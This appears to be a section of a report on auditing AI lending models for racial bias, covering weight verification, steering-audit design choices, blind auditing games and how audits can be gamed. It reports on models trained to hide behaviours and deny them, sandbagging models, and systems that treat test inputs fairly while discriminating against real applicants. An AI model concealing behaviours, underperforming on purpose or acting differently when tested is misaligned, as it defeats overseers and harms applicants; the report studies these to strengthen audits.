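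A bank that rents a closed model cannot give auditors the model's weights. It can still run outcome audits, including tests of alternative prompts, but it depends on the vendor for any audit of internal mechanisms. The bank could make its contract conditional on the vendor running an independent auditor's tests through a research interface. Those tests should use the bank's own prompt, because changing the prompt can reverse the direction of a racial gap, as it did for Command R.

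### Is it the model in use?

An auditor who inspects one model while the bank uses another learns little about the bank's decisions. Even two copies of the same weights can behave differently, as copies of Gemma 3 did in the pain-treatment audit. An audit report should therefore record the compression, software settings and prompt as well as the weights.

The auditor can identify the weights by computing a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. The bank's engineers do the same for the file on their production server, and the codes should match. Because this relies on the engineers' honesty, the auditor should also replay past decisions. If she runs 300 randomly chosen applications from the bank's logs through her copy and every score matches, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the logged decisions came from a different system.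 She should compare scores to several decimal places, allowing for small rounding differences between machines, because two different models will often make the same yes-or-no decision.

If a vendor hosts the model, the bank can't compute the hash. Charnock and colleagues mention two technologies for giving outsiders access without exposing secrets, and both could also help to confirm which model the vendor is running. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can certify which program it is running. A zero-knowledge proof could let a vendor prove that an output came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. The researchers think both need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale. Meanwhile, a bank can send the vendor the same test applications every week. A sudden change in the scores would suggest that the vendor had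 altered the model, but it wouldn't show how.

### What would a standard have to fix?

Zhang and colleagues sort the methods for studying language models' internals into six ways of locating the parts responsible for a behaviour and three ways of steering them. A standard would first have to specify a method. Specifying steering along a difference in means would still leave at least seven decisions open.

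| Choice | How it can change the verdict | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Concept dataset | Saul-7B's sensitivity was 19.66 with one dataset and 4.62 with another | Use two datasets from independent sources and report both results |
| Layer | Steering worked best in Gemma's middle layers but in Qwen2.5's later ones | Choose the layer on one set of applications and measure the effect on another |
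| Size of the intervention | Gemma's decisions flipped at 40 times the average difference between groups | Stay within the range of real applications and report larger doses separately |
| Control directions | Any large disturbance might cause denials | Compare with at least 99 control directions of equal length |
| Coherence | Llama 3.1 stopped giving usable answers | Record "no result" if "approve" and "deny" together get less than 90% of the probability |
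| Threshold ε | A slope of 5.11 points fails if ε is 5 and passes if ε is 6 | Set ε before the audit, in percentage points |
| Sample size | A small sample can miss a large effect | Test until the confidence interval is narrower than the range from −ε to +ε |

The numbers in the last column are only suggestions, but an auditor who can choose them after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. Tripathy and Buckmann steered Gemma at 24 layers, with seven doses and four combinations of starting decision and direction, which makes 672 results. If each result had a 1% chance of crossing the pass mark by accident, an auditor would expect about seven false alarms.

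Cyberey and colleagues avoid some of this by choosing the layer that best distinguishes the two ends of the concept on separate texts. But the layer where the difference is clearest may not be the one where it affects decisions, as with Gemma's late layers.

An auditor needs to know how much applications normally vary along the direction to set a realistic dose. Suppose the two groups' averages are one unit apart and applications within each group have a standard deviation of three units. About 98% of each group lies within seven units of its average, so a dose of five is within the ordinary range and a dose of 40 is far outside it. If the standard deviation were only half a unit, even a dose of five would be extreme. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the texts they used to set their scale may not represent the inputs in a real audit.

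Control directions show how much of the effect any disturbance of the same size would cause. If *k* of *B* controls change at least as many decisions as the race direction does, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*). With 99 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and it rises to 0.04 if three controls change at least as many decisions as the race direction. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, reports that researchers typically test concepts against randomly sampled ones in this way. Activations may hardly ever vary along a random direction, so a closer comparison is the difference in activations between two shuffled groups of names, scaled to the same length as the race direction.

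*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests running the same analysis on a network with random weights as another control. Such a network has learned nothing about race, but it would still compute different activations for different names, so two sets of 15 names would usually have different average activations. A standard that failed models for any encoded difference could therefore fail an untrained network.

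Auditors also need to check that the model performs its task. Tripathy and Buckmann mention that the version of Gemma without instruction training approved every mortgage application, whatever the credit risk, so any comparison of its approval rates would show no gap between groups. A standard should require evidence that approvals rise with credit scores, both with and without steering.

The threshold and the sample size depend on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, the vendor benefits from testing as few applications as possible, whereas if the auditor presumes that the gap exceeds ε, the vendor has to test enough applications to rule that out.

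The 95% confidence interval for Gemma's gap in approvals runs from −0.48 to +0.75 points. Under the stricter presumption, Gemma would pass if ε were 1 point but fail if ε were 0.5, although the measured gap is well below both. The steering sample was much smaller, with only 32 approvals. Even if none had flipped, the true flip rate could have been as high as 9%.

### Would dual-layer testing work?

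Tripathy and Buckmann propose "dual-layer testing", which would examine the model's internals in addition to the usual comparison of outputs. Regulators could require vendors to show that injecting the average difference between groups at decision-critical layers doesn't systematically alter decisions. Vendors might also have to show that the model stays fair under hostile prompts, fine-tuning and changes to its architecture.

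The injection test would wrongly fail a model like the toy lender, or one that reacts to any strong disturbance by denying loans. The fine-tuning requirement could fail almost every model. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma, a model with 12 billion parameters, discriminate consistently by training just 5,888 added parameters on 500 pairs of applications. The computing cost less than a dollar. But they trained it to discriminate, so the result is weak evidence of any bias it already had. A bank can better address the risk of such training by controlling who may retrain its model.

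Other models would wrongly pass a standardised audit. Tripathy and Buckmann caution that Llama 3.1's incoherence under steering isn't necessarily a sign of robustness, but the model would pass under a rule that only counted flipped decisions. A model could also pass with the standard mortgage prompt but discriminate once the bank added a description of its company culture. A direction built from first names might miss a penalty for attending a historically Black college.

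The test would be more useful if its results predicted which models will discriminate in practice. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* reports an exploratory attempt to predict this. When more of a model's influential internal features were related to race or gender, the model tended to show larger gaps later, under realistic hiring prompts. But the researchers drew no strong conclusions. They had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

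Until someone shows that injection results predict real gaps, regulators have little basis for using them as a pass mark, though they could still ask vendors to report the results. A more defensible second layer would keep the doses within the range of real applications and test the bank's decisions under a sample of ordinary prompts, before and after removing the race direction.

### Testing the auditors

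Regulators could test an audit method on models with known faults. One team would plant a bias in some models and leave others clean, and several auditors would examine them all without knowing which are which. The method's miss rate is the share of biased models the auditors fail to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models they flag.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did something close to this in medicine. They trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. In eight of the copies, the flaw lowered the predicted risk for a particular subgroup, so that a patient whose risk should have been 50% might be given 27%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using only queries. Liu and Yang had fixed the scoring rules in advance, and a program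 applied them.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. Many of the problems it reported across the study were real but small irregularities, while about 15% of those the researchers could check weren't in the model at all. Without the clean models, the auditor would have looked nearly perfect. Its three runs on each model always gave the same result for the planted flaw, so the 72 runs provided no more information than 24 runs, one per model, would have. Repeating an audit with the same auditor therefore can't replace using several independent auditors.

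Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of two neural networks, but this barely improved the accuracy of its descriptions. A simple script, written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect, found all 24 flaws using only queries.

The evidence from language models also favours queries. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best query-based tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or steer activations helped with some versions, but on average they made the agent slightly less successful on the versions trained most effectively not to confess.

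One of the 14 behaviours resembled discrimination. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company, Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely detected this with chat access, and none of the internal tools helped. A query-based tool did help, by having the model write the user's side of conversations. The users it wrote were from Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs across two versions of the model. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of internal evidence. *AuditBench* also can't measure how often an audit raises a false alarm, because every version had a planted behaviour.

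*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) did include harmless models. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those two. In the first round, the auditors caught one underperformer, missed the other, and accused all three harmless models. Probes of the activations identified one underperformer but also raised false alarms about harmless quirks that the first team had trained in, such as frequent use of double negatives.

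None of these three tests involved racial or sex bias in lending or hiring, but Tripathy and Buckmann's fine-tuning method shows how cheaply someone could build one that did. An organiser could make four kinds of copy of one lending model:

- an ordinary copy with no planted bias
- a copy that approves fewer applicants with Black-associated names
- a copy that does so only when the prompt describes the bank's culture
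- a decoy that has learned to pronounce names from many cultures, and so represents them in more detail, but treats applicants equally

The organiser should fine-tune the ordinary copies too, on a harmless task, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that auditors might recognise. She should also plant the bias using several training methods, since success rates in *AuditBench* depended heavily on the method. Mechanism audits would prove useful if they caught copies of the third kind that outcome audits missed, without also flagging the decoys.

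The number of clean models matters as much as the number of biased ones. If a method flags none of 20 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be 14%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models with no false alarms. Even a moderate false-alarm rate is a problem if few models are biased. Suppose 50 of 1,000 banks use a biased model, and an audit flags 90% of those banks but also 20% of the others. It would flag 45 banks correctly and 190 wrongly.

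### How could a vendor game the audit?

Cyberey and colleagues warn that vendors facing outcome audits may train a model to do well on the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. Vendors could use the same tactic against internal measurements. Suppose a vendor knows that the regulator will measure the difference in means at one layer, and penalises that difference during training. The model might end up with an internal number that is −1 or +1, equally often, for applicants with white-associated names, and −3 or +3, equally often, for those with Black-associated names. Both averages are zero, so the regulator measures no difference, but the next layer can still distinguish the groups by the size of the number. A developer honestly trying to remove the bias could produce the same result by accident.

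A limit on the raw length of the difference would be even easier to evade. A developer could shrink all the activations, and with them the difference, by a factor of ten without changing any decisions, because layers usually rescale their inputs. A standard should therefore express effects as changes in decisions, or at least relative to the size of the activations.

Companies can manipulate explanations too. Casper and colleagues cite research in which adversaries exploited common explanation methods to make harmful decisions look innocent. These methods often test a system on artificial applications, so a company could build one that recognises those applications, treats them fairly, and discriminates against real people. Replaying logged decisions would help to catch this, because the system made them in ordinary use.

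Regulators can publish the method but keep the names, prompts and concept texts secret, and replace them regularly, as examination boards do with questions. They can also require a second method that the vendor hasn't trained against. Even without training the model to pass, a bank could commission several audits with different datasets or layers and publish only the one it passed. To prevent this, the auditor should register her plan before she sees the model, as Liu and Yang did in a private repository, and the bank should have to disclose every audit it commissions.

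### A one-page report

A single pass or fail would hide most of what an auditor has learned, so the report should list each kind of difference on its own line. The example below does this for the mortgage model, using Tripathy and Buckmann's results. Its ε of 1 percentage point for approvals is illustrative, not a legal limit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters, instruction-tuned, 16-bit precision |
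| Use | Research test bed that approves or denies a mortgage from one short prompt |
| Access and identity | Full weights; no deployed system to compare with |
| Sample | 1,500 matched pairs using 15 white-associated and 15 Black-associated names |
| Competence | Approvals rise with credit score |
| Operative difference | None found above ε. Approval rates were 27.27% for white-associated names and 27.13% for Black-associated names, a gap of 0.13 points (95% interval −0.48 to +0.75) |
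| Triggerable difference | Found with hostile prompts. The best prompt from each of four automated searches opened gaps of 27.6, 21.6, 7.8 and 1.8 points on 500 new pairs. Risk under ordinary prompt edits unknown |
| Steerable difference | Found, but the cause is unclear. Nearly all of 32 approvals became denials at 40 times the average difference, in layers 18 to 24. No controls of equal length, and no doses below five times the average difference |
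| Encoded difference | Found. The average difference between the two sets of names was about 1% of the size of the activations in the two layers compared |
| Not tested | Sex, age and disability; unequal results among real applicants; a matching search for prompts that harm white-associated names |
| Next steps | Test a sample of ordinary prompts; repeat the steering with equal-length controls and smaller doses |
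| Repeat the audit | After any change to the prompt, weights, compression or software |
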